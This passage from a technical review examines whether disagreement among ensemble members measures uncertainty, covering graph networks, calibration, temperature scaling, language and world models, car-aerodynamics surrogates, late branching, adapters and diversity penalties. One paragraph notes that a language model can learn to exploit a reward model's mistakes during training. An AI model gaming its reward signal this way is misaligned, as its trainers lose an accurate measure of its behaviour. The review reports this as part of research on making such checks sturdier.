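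Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to their size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps. Each layer of a message-passing network updates every node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours.

Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets. In classification, an ensemble assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network, compared with about 20% more in well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%, and 14% in the best case. Most of this gain came from a more accurate average prediction. When they kept the ensemble's average but replaced its uncertainty estimate with that of one randomly chosen member, the results were almost as good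 on two of three regression datasets.

The members' weights differed, since averaging them into a single network generally gave a worse model than one member alone. But different weights do not guarantee useful diversity, because two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes a network's weights without changing its output.

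Vieira and colleagues link the agreement to the smoothing effect of message passing. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between their predictions. Suppose the members fit the training nodes exactly and their average energy is at most ρ. Then

total ensemble variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here E_min is the lowest energy of any fit to the training labels, and λ measures how well the other nodes are connected to the training nodes.

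Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, and the end nodes have training labels 0 and 2. If the prediction for the middle node is z, the energy is z² + (2 − z)², which has a minimum of 2 at z = 1. The middle node has two connections, so λ = 2. With an energy budget of ρ = 2.5, the variance at the middle node is at most (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25. With a budget of 2, all members would have to predict exactly 1, even if the true value were different.

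Ensembling helped most on the one regression dataset where neighbouring nodes tend to have dissimilar values. This fits the bound, because a network needs a larger energy budget to represent such data.

The agreement made predictions worse on a dataset of traffic speeds, where the task is to fill in speeds on unmeasured parts of a road network. The ensemble's members were overconfident in the same way, and its average loss was 2.39 as a result, much worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same broad distribution for every location. A Bayesian network of the same family had a loss of 1.32, so message passing does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates, and the bound alone cannot explain the ensemble's failure.

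Vieira and colleagues did not vary width in their main experiments, so their results provide little information about the effect of size. They do show that close agreement is not evidence that a network has reached the wide limit.

### Disagreement while a network overfits

Two related studies followed disagreement during training, rather than only at the end as in the comparisons so far, and linked it to overfitting, when training error still falls but test error rises. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall, 2022) states a theorem that when all the linear regression models in an ensemble overfit at the same time, the agreement between them decreases. The models start from random weights and are trained by gradient descent. *United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023) gives a version for models that share a training set.

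The proof compares the direction a model's weights would move to lower the training error with the direction they would move to lower the test error. A model overfits exactly when the two directions are negatively correlated. Under certain asymptotic assumptions, disagreement is approximately the negative of the average correlation, so it rises as the correlation turns negative.

Without these assumptions, the result can fail even for a model with one weight. Suppose a weight of 3 fits the training data best and a weight of 2 fits the test data best. Two models start with weights of 0 and 1, and each training step halves their distance to 3. Their weights are 2.25 and 2.5 after two steps, and 2.625 and 2.75 after three. Both models overfitted in the third step, since their weights moved further from 2, but the gap between them halved.

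The experiments on deep networks are therefore more informative than the theorem. Shwartz and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. At first the networks learned the correctly labelled images in much the same order, and agreement rose. When they began to memorise the wrong labels, each did so at a different pace, and agreement fell, then sometimes rose again. They did not see this link between memorisation and agreement where no overfitting occurred.

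Stern and colleagues also found disagreement on test images. They counted how many of five networks trained on noisy labels made each mistake. In many of their settings, most mistakes were made by only one or two of the networks, so a vote could correct them. On harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, more of the mistakes were shared by a majority. Correct predictions were also more stable during training. A class that few networks had predicted earlier in training was usually wrong, even if the ensemble chose it at the end.

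Rising disagreement does not reliably indicate overfitting. The language models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied diverged during a stage of training when every model was improving.

### Why networks can disagree as often as they err

Jiang and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet18 networks disagreed nearly as often as they made errors, whereas infinitely wide random features models never disagree but still make errors. These results are compatible because the disagreement rate stays close to the error rate until there is almost no variation between models left for averaging to remove.

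The Gaussian formulas for two classes make this precise. Let e₁ be the error of one learner and e∞ the error of an infinite ensemble. When all the rates are small, the formulas give

disagreement rate ≈ √(2·(e₁² − e∞²))

| Share of one learner's error that averaging removes | Disagreement rate relative to error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 122% |
| 29% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 10% |

Two learners disagree as often as they err when averaging would remove just 29% of their errors, even though they can share the other 71%. For disagreement to drop to a tenth of the error rate, averaging must remove almost none of the errors, and few networks in these experiments were close to that point.

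The convolutional networks of Geiger and colleagues fit this scale only roughly because they had ten classes. With 40 to 64 channels, averaging removed about 30% to 40% of the error, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of 1.0 to 1.1 times the error. With 1,280 channels, about 46 times the width at the threshold, averaging removed at most 14% of the error, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of at most 0.73 times the error.

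Their odd-versus-even digit task has two classes, so the formulas apply more directly. The estimates below use their fitted curve for a single network's error. They assume Gaussian outputs and an ensemble error of 5.4% at every size, and ignore any leftover effect of the starting functions. The row for 100 million parameters is an extrapolation.

| Parameters | Error of one network | Estimated disagreement rate |
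|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| 1 million | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 million | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 5.4% | 0% |

An ordinary ResNet18 seems to belong in the upper part of such a table. Its standard width of 64 is only about six times the width at which Somepalli and colleagues found the error peak with noisy labels. In experiments by Abe and colleagues, widening it fourfold still helped, which suggests that some private error remained at the standard width. The threshold also moves towards larger networks as the number of training examples grows, so a network that is very wide for 10,000 images may be only moderately wide for a million.

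The loss function determines where the threshold lies and how sharp the peak is. With a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the margin is large enough, the threshold comes earlier than with squared loss. Just past this threshold, a network can separate the classes only by a margin tiny relative to its outputs, so training has to scale the outputs up greatly. Cross-entropy never reaches its minimum, and Geiger and colleagues expect this to blur the peak. Stopping training early also weakens the peak.

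In random features models, label noise raises both the error private to each learner and the error the learners share, but only the private error disappears as the learners widen. Moderately wide networks like those of Stern and colleagues therefore disagree more when trained on the same wrong labels than on clean ones, while extremely wide networks should tend to make the same mistakes.

A user with labelled test examples can tell which case applies by comparing the error of the average with the error of its members. Two members will disagree about as often as each one errs if averaging removes about a third of the mistakes, but only about a fifth as often if it removes 1%.

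## Whether confidence scores serve better than disagreement

Every classifier that outputs probabilities already gives a confidence score. Measuring disagreement takes at least one more training run, which is worthwhile only if disagreement adds information that the score lacks. In the random features theory, it adds none once the user has averaged the models' outputs. In tests on real systems, whether disagreement is more useful than confidence depends on what the user wants the estimate for.

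### What users need from an uncertainty estimate

A doctor who uses a model's reading of a scan to decide on a biopsy needs well-calibrated probabilities. A hospital that can get a second opinion on one scan in ten only needs the scans ranked by how likely the model is to misread them. If the hospital buys a new scanner, it needs a warning that the new images differ from the training images.

An estimate can rank inputs well even if its probabilities don't match observed frequencies, and the reverse is also possible. Halving all of a two-class model's raw outputs changes its probabilities but not how they rank the inputs. If a model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input, that confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions perfectly but can't rank the inputs, because it is the same for all of them.

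Disagreement starts at a disadvantage on the doctor's problem, because a disagreement rate is not a probability of error and, in wide random features models, it shrinks faster than the error as the models grow. Confidence scores are at least on a probability scale, but they can be far too high.

### Four classifiers with the same random features

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, calculated how far confidence scores can be trusted in random features models. They used twice as many training examples as input dimensions. A hidden rule gives each input a probability of belonging to class +1, and the label is drawn at random with that probability. The labels are so noisy that even someone who knew the rule would predict 33.2% of them wrongly.

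They compared four classifiers:

- The ordinary classifier is a single learner with logistic loss and a ridge penalty, like those of Loureiro and colleagues.
- The Laplace classifier surrounds the ordinary classifier's weights with a Gaussian cloud, which is wider where the training loss is flatter, and averages the confidence over the cloud. It predicts the same classes with less confidence.
- The empirical Bayes classifier averages the confidence over all possible weights, giving more influence to weights that fit the training labels and have a small norm. The ridge penalty sets how strongly it favours small weights.
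- The Bayes-optimal classifier also averages over weights, but it uses the true process that generated the labels. Nobody has this knowledge in practice, so it serves as a benchmark.

The ridge penalty matters as much as the type of classifier. Clarté and colleagues tried a penalty of almost zero, the penalties that gave the fewest errors and the lowest logistic loss on new data, and, for empirical Bayes, the penalty with the highest *evidence*. The evidence is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels when it averages over all weights before fitting.

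Their measure of calibration at a score ℓ is

miscalibration = ℓ − average true probability of class +1 among inputs with score ℓ

They mostly report miscalibration at a score of ℓ = 0.75. If inputs with a score of 75% belong to class +1 only 60% of the time, the miscalibration is 0.15, and the classifier is overconfident. A negative value means underconfidence. If the score is unrelated to the true probabilities, these inputs belong to class +1 50% of the time on average, and the miscalibration is 0.25.

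### Overconfidence peaks at the interpolation threshold

The ordinary classifier is overconfident at every size when trained with almost no penalty. Its miscalibration follows the same double-descent curve as the test error, rising to 0.25 at the interpolation threshold and then falling as the model gains features.

This may be because classifiers just past the threshold have very large weights. Most of their outputs lie far from zero, which corresponds to near-certainty. The classifiers give a score of 75% only to inputs almost exactly on the boundary, where the true probability is close to 50%. Larger models separate the classes by a wider margin and can do so with smaller weights.

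A well-chosen penalty removes the peak in the error, but not always the peak in miscalibration. The penalty that gives the fewest errors leaves the classifier overconfident, most of all near the threshold. The penalty that gives the lowest loss produces better probabilities, which change from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident as the model grows. Empirical Bayes with the highest evidence keeps miscalibration close to zero at all sizes, with no peak.

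In earlier theoretical work, Bai and colleagues found that unpenalised logistic regression is more overconfident when it has more parameters per example. In their model the number of parameters equals the number of input dimensions, so the two cannot vary separately. Clarté and colleagues varied only the number of parameters and found that adding more past the threshold can improve calibration.

### Accuracy and calibration as competing goals

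The penalty that gives the highest accuracy therefore does not give the best calibration. The number of errors depends only on the sign of each output, so choosing the penalty by that number ignores how large the outputs are. Choosing it by logistic loss takes their size into account, because the loss rises steeply when a confident prediction is wrong.

The evidence has the same property. It equals the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each training label given the earlier ones, so it is high only if the model gives high probability to labels it has not yet been fitted to. This probably explains why empirical Bayes stays calibrated with the evidence-maximising penalty. Averaging over weights is not enough for calibration, since empirical Bayes with the error-minimising penalty is also overconfident, and its error is within about 0.00001 of the ordinary classifier's. With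 the evidence-maximising penalty, its error is slightly higher and almost the same as that of the ordinary classifier with the loss-minimising penalty, so the penalty that gives the best probabilities does not give the best boundary.

A user with some labelled data can avoid most of this conflict with *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017. It divides every raw output by a constant T, chosen to minimise the loss on labelled examples that the model did not train on. This does not change the predicted classes.

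A single constant works well here because of the Gaussian theory. For a target of variance 1 and a learner's output μ, the target's output has mean mμ/q0, as before, and label noise of variance τ² raises its variance to v = 1 − m²/q0 + τ². Averaging the logistic function over Gaussian noise has nearly the same effect as shrinking its input, so

probability of class +1 ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−μ/T)), with T = (q0/m)·√(1 + πv/8)

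The right T does not depend on μ, so one value corrects the scores at every level. For q0 = 4, m = 1 and τ² = 0.25, T is about 4.7, so a raw score of 75% corresponds to a true probability of about 56%, and a raw score of 95% to about 65%.

Clarté and colleagues calculated that temperature scaling reduces miscalibration to about 0.1% and removes its peak at the threshold. They also measured how much the Bayes-optimal probability varies among inputs with the same score. If it varies a lot, a score that is right on average is still wrong for individual inputs. After temperature scaling, this variation was smaller with the penalty that minimises error than with the one that minimises loss, though it still rose near the threshold. The best procedure in this model is therefore to choose the penalty that minimises error and then apply temperature scaling. The Laplace classifier is less dependable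 because it always lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but makes a calibrated one underconfident.

These results assume Gaussian data and fixed features. They also concern only probabilities for inputs from the training distribution, so they do not show how reliable the scores are on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why disagreement adds nothing to the averaged score in the Gaussian theory

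Loureiro and colleagues' formulas have a further consequence for ranking. It is an inference from those formulas and not one of their theorems.

The private part of a learner's output has the same variance for every input, so how often two learners disagree on an input depends only on how far the shared part s is from zero. That distance also determines how often the ensemble's average is wrong. The table uses q0 = 4 and q1 = 3.6, as before, and two possible alignments with the target.

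| Averaged output (infinite ensemble) | Confidence | Disagreement between two members | Error of the average, m = 1.782 | Error of the average, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 33.7% | 23.6% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 25.7% |

Sorting inputs by disagreement gives the same order as sorting them by the size of the averaged output. Neither measure gives the error without labels, since the last two columns differ so much.

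Disagreement is a worse measure of uncertainty when the ensemble is small. Suppose five members have the same average output on two photographs, but their outputs scatter more widely on one of them. Since the private variance is the same for both photographs, the wider scatter is due to chance. The target's expected output depends only on the average of the members' outputs, and its variance around that value is the same for every input, so no other use of the outputs can rank the inputs better than the average does.

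Counting votes also produces ties. If all five members of an ensemble agree on 95% of the inputs, those inputs are tied, though the averaged output can still rank them. Ties become more common as the members get wider. At infinite width they agree on every input, so only the averaged output can rank the inputs.

An ensemble still helps with ranking in this theory, but the improvement comes from averaging and not from measuring disagreement.

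### When disagreement could add something

The argument fails if the private variance differs between inputs. The variance is the same for all inputs in the theory because Gaussian inputs with very many dimensions have nearly the same length, but real inputs vary more in length. Suppose the features are ReLU units without an offset, so that doubling an input doubles every output. If doubling raises an input's averaged output from 0.5 to 1, its confidence rises from 62% to 73%. No predicted class changes, so the members still disagree 33.7% of the time and, for m = 1.782, the average is still wrong 23.6% of the time. The disagreement rate therefore correctly ranks the original and doubled inputs as equally uncertain, while the confidence score wrongly ranks the doubled input as more certain.

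Two inputs can also have the same averaged output but very different scatter because one is less familiar than the other. In Young's linear model, the members' outputs scatter more the further an input lies outside the directions that the training data cover. If networks learn their features, one member may also learn a feature that another misses, and the two will differ mostly on inputs where that feature matters.

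Abe and colleagues found that familiar and shifted images had almost the same ensemble variance when the members were equally uncertain, which suggests that these effects are small in at least some image classifiers.

### Language models: spread against entropy

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger reference model's predictions as the truth. They also tested how well the spread among members predicts the members' distance from those predictions on each context. They compared spread with two alternatives that need only one language model: the entropy of its prediction, and a linear probe, which is a simple model trained to predict this distance using the language model's internal activations.

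The table shows R² on held-out test text for the largest models tested in each family. A negative value means that always predicting the average would have worked better.

| Family | Spread | Entropy of one model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide C4 | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

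Spread was the best predictor in all four families. In the much smaller character-level models, entropy was more accurate than spread at every size. If larger models simply lost the information in their disagreement, we would expect the opposite pattern.

However, the choice of target favours spread. After the words "her phone number is", even a perfect model would have high entropy because any digit could follow. The reference model also has high entropy there, so the distance between them is small. Entropy wrongly marks this context as one where the model has much to learn, while spread does not. For a user who wants to know whether the predicted digit will be right, though, entropy correctly indicates a risk that spread misses.

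Spread also used two or three models, while entropy used only one. A closer comparison would have included the entropy of the pooled prediction, which can be computed from the same models without running them again. The probe was trained on only 1,152 contexts, so its poor results may be due more to a shortage of training data than to a lack of information in the activations.

### World models: disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar actions

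Robots and game-playing programs often use a *world model*, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after a series of actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether such networks disagree more when their errors are larger. Five networks with different initial weights predicted the features that a fixed image model would extract from images of a simulated running robot.

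When the actions came from a policy for the running task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. A value of 1 would mean that the two put all cases in the same order. With random actions the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement ranked cases by error no better than a random order would. Vakalis also varied separately how far the starting situation and the later actions departed from what the policy would produce, and the correlation weakened as either departure grew.

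Disagreement stopped working where the user needed it most, which is a serious problem for using it to flag unfamiliar inputs. The networks' predictions also drifted towards situations typical of the training data. Networks that drift in the same direction could agree on a wrong outcome, but Vakalis did not establish that this caused the failure.

One might try to repair the signal by adding a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. In the original five networks, a half-and-half mix of the two ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, by 0.024 in rank correlation. Vakalis then applied the same mix, unchanged, to two other families of world models:

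| Family | Disagreement | Mix | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The mix did slightly worse in both, and distance alone did much worse. Disagreement transferred better, although its quality varied greatly between families. All these tests used the same simulated robot and none included a confidence score, so they show where disagreement fails but not whether a confidence score would have done better.

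### Engineering simulations: a learned error estimate against disagreement

A more direct comparison comes from car design. Simulating the airflow around a car is slow, so engineers train neural networks to approximate the result. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on 3,252 cars with sloping rear ends (fastbacks). They tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a similar shape, and 100 estate cars, which have a much blunter rear.

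The comparison covered three methods of estimating uncertainty. The first used the scatter of its members' predictions in an ensemble of five networks. The second, dropout, used the scatter of 20 predictions from one network with random units switched off. The third replaced a network's output layer with a Gaussian process and added a small network that learned how large the remaining errors tend to be. This learned estimate plays much the same role as a confidence score, because it comes from a single model trained on its own errors.

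| | Gaussian process with learned error | Gaussian process alone | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside the 95% interval, fastbacks | 90.0% | – | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| The same after rescaling | 94.9% | – | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| The same after rescaling, estate cars | 91.1% | – | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Rank correlation with error within a fastback | 0.726 | 0.612 | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.514 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.562 |
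| AUROC, estate cars against fastbacks | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.883 |

The learned error estimate was best at finding the inaccurate parts of a familiar car. Each simulation gives the same result every time, so the errors contain no noise. An estimate trained on these errors can also detect mistakes that the members of an ensemble would share. The learned estimate made up most of the total uncertainty, and the Gaussian process's own standard deviation was only 9.6% as large as the total.

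The ensemble was best at recognising estate cars, with an AUROC of 0.883. No method could reliably recognise notchbacks, for which every AUROC was close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Even on estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher than on fastbacks, but its estimated uncertainty was only 11% higher.

Tangsali and colleagues also tested a form of *selective prediction*, in which a system declines to answer when it is most uncertain. They sent the cars with the most uncertain pressure predictions back to the slow simulator, and measured the gap between this order and an ideal one that sends back the worst predictions first. On fastbacks, the Gaussian process with learned error had a smaller gap than the ensemble (0.013 against 0.030). On estate cars, the ensemble had the smaller gap (0.023 against 0.037). Several of the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences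 are suggestive at most.

Designers usually care more about total drag than pressure at each point. No method's uncertainty estimates tracked the error in drag consistently enough to show which method was best. This is partly because a network may misjudge the drag of all cars in the same direction, and ranking the cars cannot reveal such a shared bias.

The ensemble needed five training runs, and the Gaussian process needed one. The two approaches could be combined by having each ensemble member also learn to estimate its own errors, but Tangsali and colleagues did not test this.

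### Rescaling both kinds of uncertainty

If confidence scores and disagreement carry different information, the user has to decide how much weight to give each. Averaging the ensemble members' probabilities leaves that weighting to training settings such as the learning rate and weight penalty, which affect how much the members disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) instead fit the weight to labelled data in *JUCAL*.

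Their method uses two constants. Each member's raw outputs become

[average output + c₂ · (member's output − average output)] / c₁

The method then converts these outputs to probabilities and averages them over the members. The constant c₁ is a temperature, and c₂ widens or narrows the disagreement. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest loss on the labelled data.

An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary temperature scaling. Two members judge two photographs, and positive outputs mean "cat".

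| | Photograph C | Photograph D |
|---|---|---|
| Members' raw outputs | 2 and 6 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Averaged probability of "cat" | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| After temperature scaling of the average, T = 2 | 79.7% | 77.7% |
| After joint rescaling, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% |

Temperature scaling lowers both probabilities and leaves photograph C ahead. Doubling the disagreement lowers only the probability for photograph C, where the members differ, and reverses the order. In the Gaussian theory, c₂ cannot improve the ranking, because every input has the same private variance. Any real improvement in ranking from c₂ would therefore be evidence that disagreement adds information to the averaged score.

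Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set. The ensembles combined up to 50 fine-tuned language models of 17 to 770 million parameters each. JUCAL lowered the loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also shortened by up to 20% the list of classes needed to include the right one with a chosen reliability, usually 99%. Ranking improved on most datasets, both in separating the classes and in selective prediction, where the most uncertain texts get no answer. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction changed neither measure of ranking.

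Using JUCAL can help more than enlarging the ensemble. On most datasets, five members with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling. On DBpedia, five members with JUCAL, trained on a tenth of the data, had a lower loss than any ensemble without it, including those with 50 members trained on all the data.

However, these results don't isolate the value of disagreement. Applying a temperature to each member before averaging, with no separate constant for disagreement, also consistently improved class separation and shortened the lists. The members came from different architectures and training settings, so they probably differed more than members that vary only in their random seed. Heiss and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

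After rescaling, the two kinds of uncertainty behaved more as their names suggest. In ensembles of 50 models, epistemic uncertainty was substantially lower with the full training set than with a tenth of it on all six tasks. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent change.

All such corrections need labelled examples, and Heiss and colleagues used fairly large sets. Tangsali and colleagues needed only 100 labelled cars to bring all three methods close to the intended 95% on new fastbacks, because they fitted one constant for each predicted quantity. But a constant that is right for familiar inputs can fail on others. In a second test, they rescaled networks on aircraft wing sections at ordinary angles to the airflow, then applied them to angles outside the training range. The typical error was 4.7 times the stated standard deviation for the Gaussian process with learned error and 2.0 times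 for dropout. The engineers could not have discovered this using labels from the ordinary angles, and would have had to run new simulations at the more extreme ones.

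## Whether disagreement can be restored by making the models differ more

Rescaling can enlarge an ensemble's existing disagreement, but it adds nothing on inputs where all the members give the same output. Producing disagreement on those inputs requires members that differ more. In the ensembles that need the least compute to train, the members share most of their training, and experiments suggest that this sharing removes much of their disagreement.

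### Several models inside one network

Kirsch's idea of implicit ensembling is that a wide network works like an average of many models. If averaging inside the network hides the disagreement, one could recover it from a single network by splitting that network into sub-models and comparing their predictions. Many image networks, for example, have a pooling step that averages what they have computed for different parts of a photograph. Kirsch reports that splitting recovered epistemic uncertainty in small fully connected networks and in large image models based on ResNets and vision transformers.

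The recovered disagreement is hard to interpret because many different sets of sub-models have the same average. An output of 2 could be the average of 1.9 and 2.1 or of −3 and 7, and a method that searches for sub-models that differ will tend to find them. If a photograph shows a cat in one corner and grass elsewhere, sub-models that use different regions of it may disagree even though the photograph is easy to classify. The sub-models also come from a single training run, so they may share its errors.

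### Splitting one training run

Two models can also share the first part of their training and then continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this late branching with character-level models trained on 200 bytes of text per parameter. They saved each model at four points during training and started a second run from each saved copy. The second run used the same remaining text as the original run, but in a different order.

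The table shows how much spread these pairs kept, compared with two models that had different initial weights and data orders from the start.

| Parameters | Split after 0.5% of training | After 2.5% | After 12.5% | After 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7M | 89.9% | 83.7% | 65.9% | 24.7% |
| 21.2M | 94.4% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 30.7% |
| 169.9M | 90.5% | 83.0% | 68.8% | 38.3% |

On recent web text, the loss of spread roughly followed a power law:

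share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Splitting halfway through training therefore loses about 63% of the spread. Because the exponent is close to one half, sharing the early part of training reduces the spread most. Sharing the first eighth loses about a third of it, and the runs would have to separate within the first 1% of training to lose only 10%. This fits the sensitivity to tiny early changes that Summers and Dinneen found.

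The savings in computation are modest in comparison. Sharing half of the training reduces computation by 25% for a pair and 40% for an ensemble of five, relative to separate runs. In one comparison of models with 2.8 million parameters, the members had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte whether they trained independently or split after 62.5% of training. But pooling their predictions lowered the loss by 0.030 for the independent pair and by only 0.007 for the late-branching pair.

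The law is based on only one starting model per size. It must also fail near the end of training, because two models that share all of their training are identical, but the formula still predicts 14% of the spread for them.

### Adapters on a shared model

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, needs even fewer resources. It freezes a trained model and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to each of several weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits the changes it can make. For a matrix with 512 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 262,144. A user can therefore train and store several sets of adapters for one large model with fairly little memory and computation.

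Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on models saved after 62.5% of training. These pairs kept only 9% to 18% of the spread of independent models. Pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point kept two to four times as much. A higher rank improved each member but did not reliably increase the spread. Even the pooled prediction of two adapters had a loss 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte higher than that of a single model that continued training all its weights. The adapters also used different optimiser settings, so their low rank may not be the only cause.

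Other researchers have reported better results for LoRA ensembles in classification. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that those experiments compared adapters with other models fine-tuned from the same base. That comparison cannot show how much disagreement the shared base had already removed.

The same problem affects *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and an ensemble helps only if its members make different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even the better ensembles did not fully prevent exploitation, because their members still shared some errors. The late-branching law may explain why the pretraining seed matters,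 since models that differ only in fine-tuning separate near the end of training. But a new pretraining run is the most expensive way to add a member.

### Bagging and diversity penalties

Models trained separately from the start can be made to differ more by *bagging*, which trains each one on its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original dataset contains, on average, about 63% of the distinct examples. Each model is therefore usually worse than one trained on the full dataset, but decision trees vary so much from sample to sample that averaging their predictions more than makes up for this. Breiman, who introduced bagging in 1996, noted that it helps only unstable learners, whose predictions change a lot with the training data.

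A *diversity penalty* is a term in the training loss that penalises ensemble members for agreeing. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four versions of this term. They also reversed its sign to discourage disagreement. They used both small networks, including an eight-layer ResNet, and large ones, including ResNet18.

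| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement encouraged | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in another 29% |
| Disagreement discouraged | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, unchanged in another 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 71.49%. Strongly encouraging disagreement lowered it to 70.16%, while slightly discouraging disagreement left it almost unchanged at 71.37%.

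Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the networks are already confident and correct. Suppose two members both assign a probability of 0.98 to the correct class. Neither can go much higher, so they can only disagree substantially if one becomes less confident. If it drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.79. If both members instead assign 0.50 to the correct class for an ambiguous photograph, one can rise to 0.80 while the other falls to 0.20, and the average stays the same. A diversity penalty therefore mostly harms large networks, whose predictions are mostly confident and correct, but it can help small networks, which make more wrong or uncertain predictions.

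Two further experiments support this explanation. In regression, where one member can overestimate a value while another underestimates it, ensembles of large networks can benefit from the penalty. The penalty also does less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities.

The penalty cannot make members disagree only where they would otherwise be wrong, because that would require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. Abe and colleagues found, with both small and large networks, that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which penalised ensembles disagreed more. A user who treats disagreement as a warning would therefore get many additional false alarms, even where the penalty makes the averaged prediction more accurate.

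### More spread without better predictions

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a diversity penalty to try to restore the spread lost through late branching. After the split at 62.5% of training, they penalised the second model for agreeing with the first, which continued to train as usual. The table shows the results in bits per byte for models with 2.8 million parameters.

| Pair | Average loss of the members | Spread | Loss of the pooled prediction |
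|---|---|---|---|
| Late branching, no penalty | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branching, half-strength penalty | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Late branching, full penalty | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

Spread can increase because the pooled prediction improves or because the members get worse. Here, almost all of the increase came from the members getting worse. The full penalty raised the spread to two thirds of the independent pair's, but achieved only 3% of that pair's advantage in pooled loss.

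Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment at four sizes up to 51 million parameters. The full penalty multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' higher loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. A user who saw only the spread would think the ensemble had become much better at detecting its own errors, although the penalty had mostly created new ones. The randomised prior functions of Osband and colleagues also add disagreement on purpose, but the user chooses them to represent plausible functions, which gives the disagreement a meaning that a penalty cannot.

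### Different architectures

Using different architectures can make ensemble members differ without making them worse. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar performance. These did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good.

Choosing better networks helped far more than mixing architectures. On both the original test sets and shifted images, the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made nearly identical predictions. With random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest was the best. Random features classifiers trained on handwritten digits showed both patterns. As the classifiers grew towards the interpolation threshold, their ensembles improved because the members disagreed more. The ensembles kept improving beyond the threshold because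 the members themselves got better, even though they disagreed less.

A user with large networks who wants accuracy should therefore prioritise the quality of the individual members. But the most accurate ensemble may be the one whose members disagree least when they are wrong, which would make their disagreement a less useful measure of uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues surveyed earlier work on diversity methods and found substantial gains only for small networks or when extra training data were available. Extra data could help because ensemble members can then disagree on unfamiliar inputs without being pushed away from correct answers on the original training examples.

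### Disagreement caused by shortcuts

Strong disagreement can also arise without any penalty, for reasons that have little to do with the input. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied *shortcuts*, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured the images by class, so a network could find the class from the colour without learning the digits' shapes. They trained ordinary ensembles of three networks and tested them on original images of zeros, which no network had seen in training.

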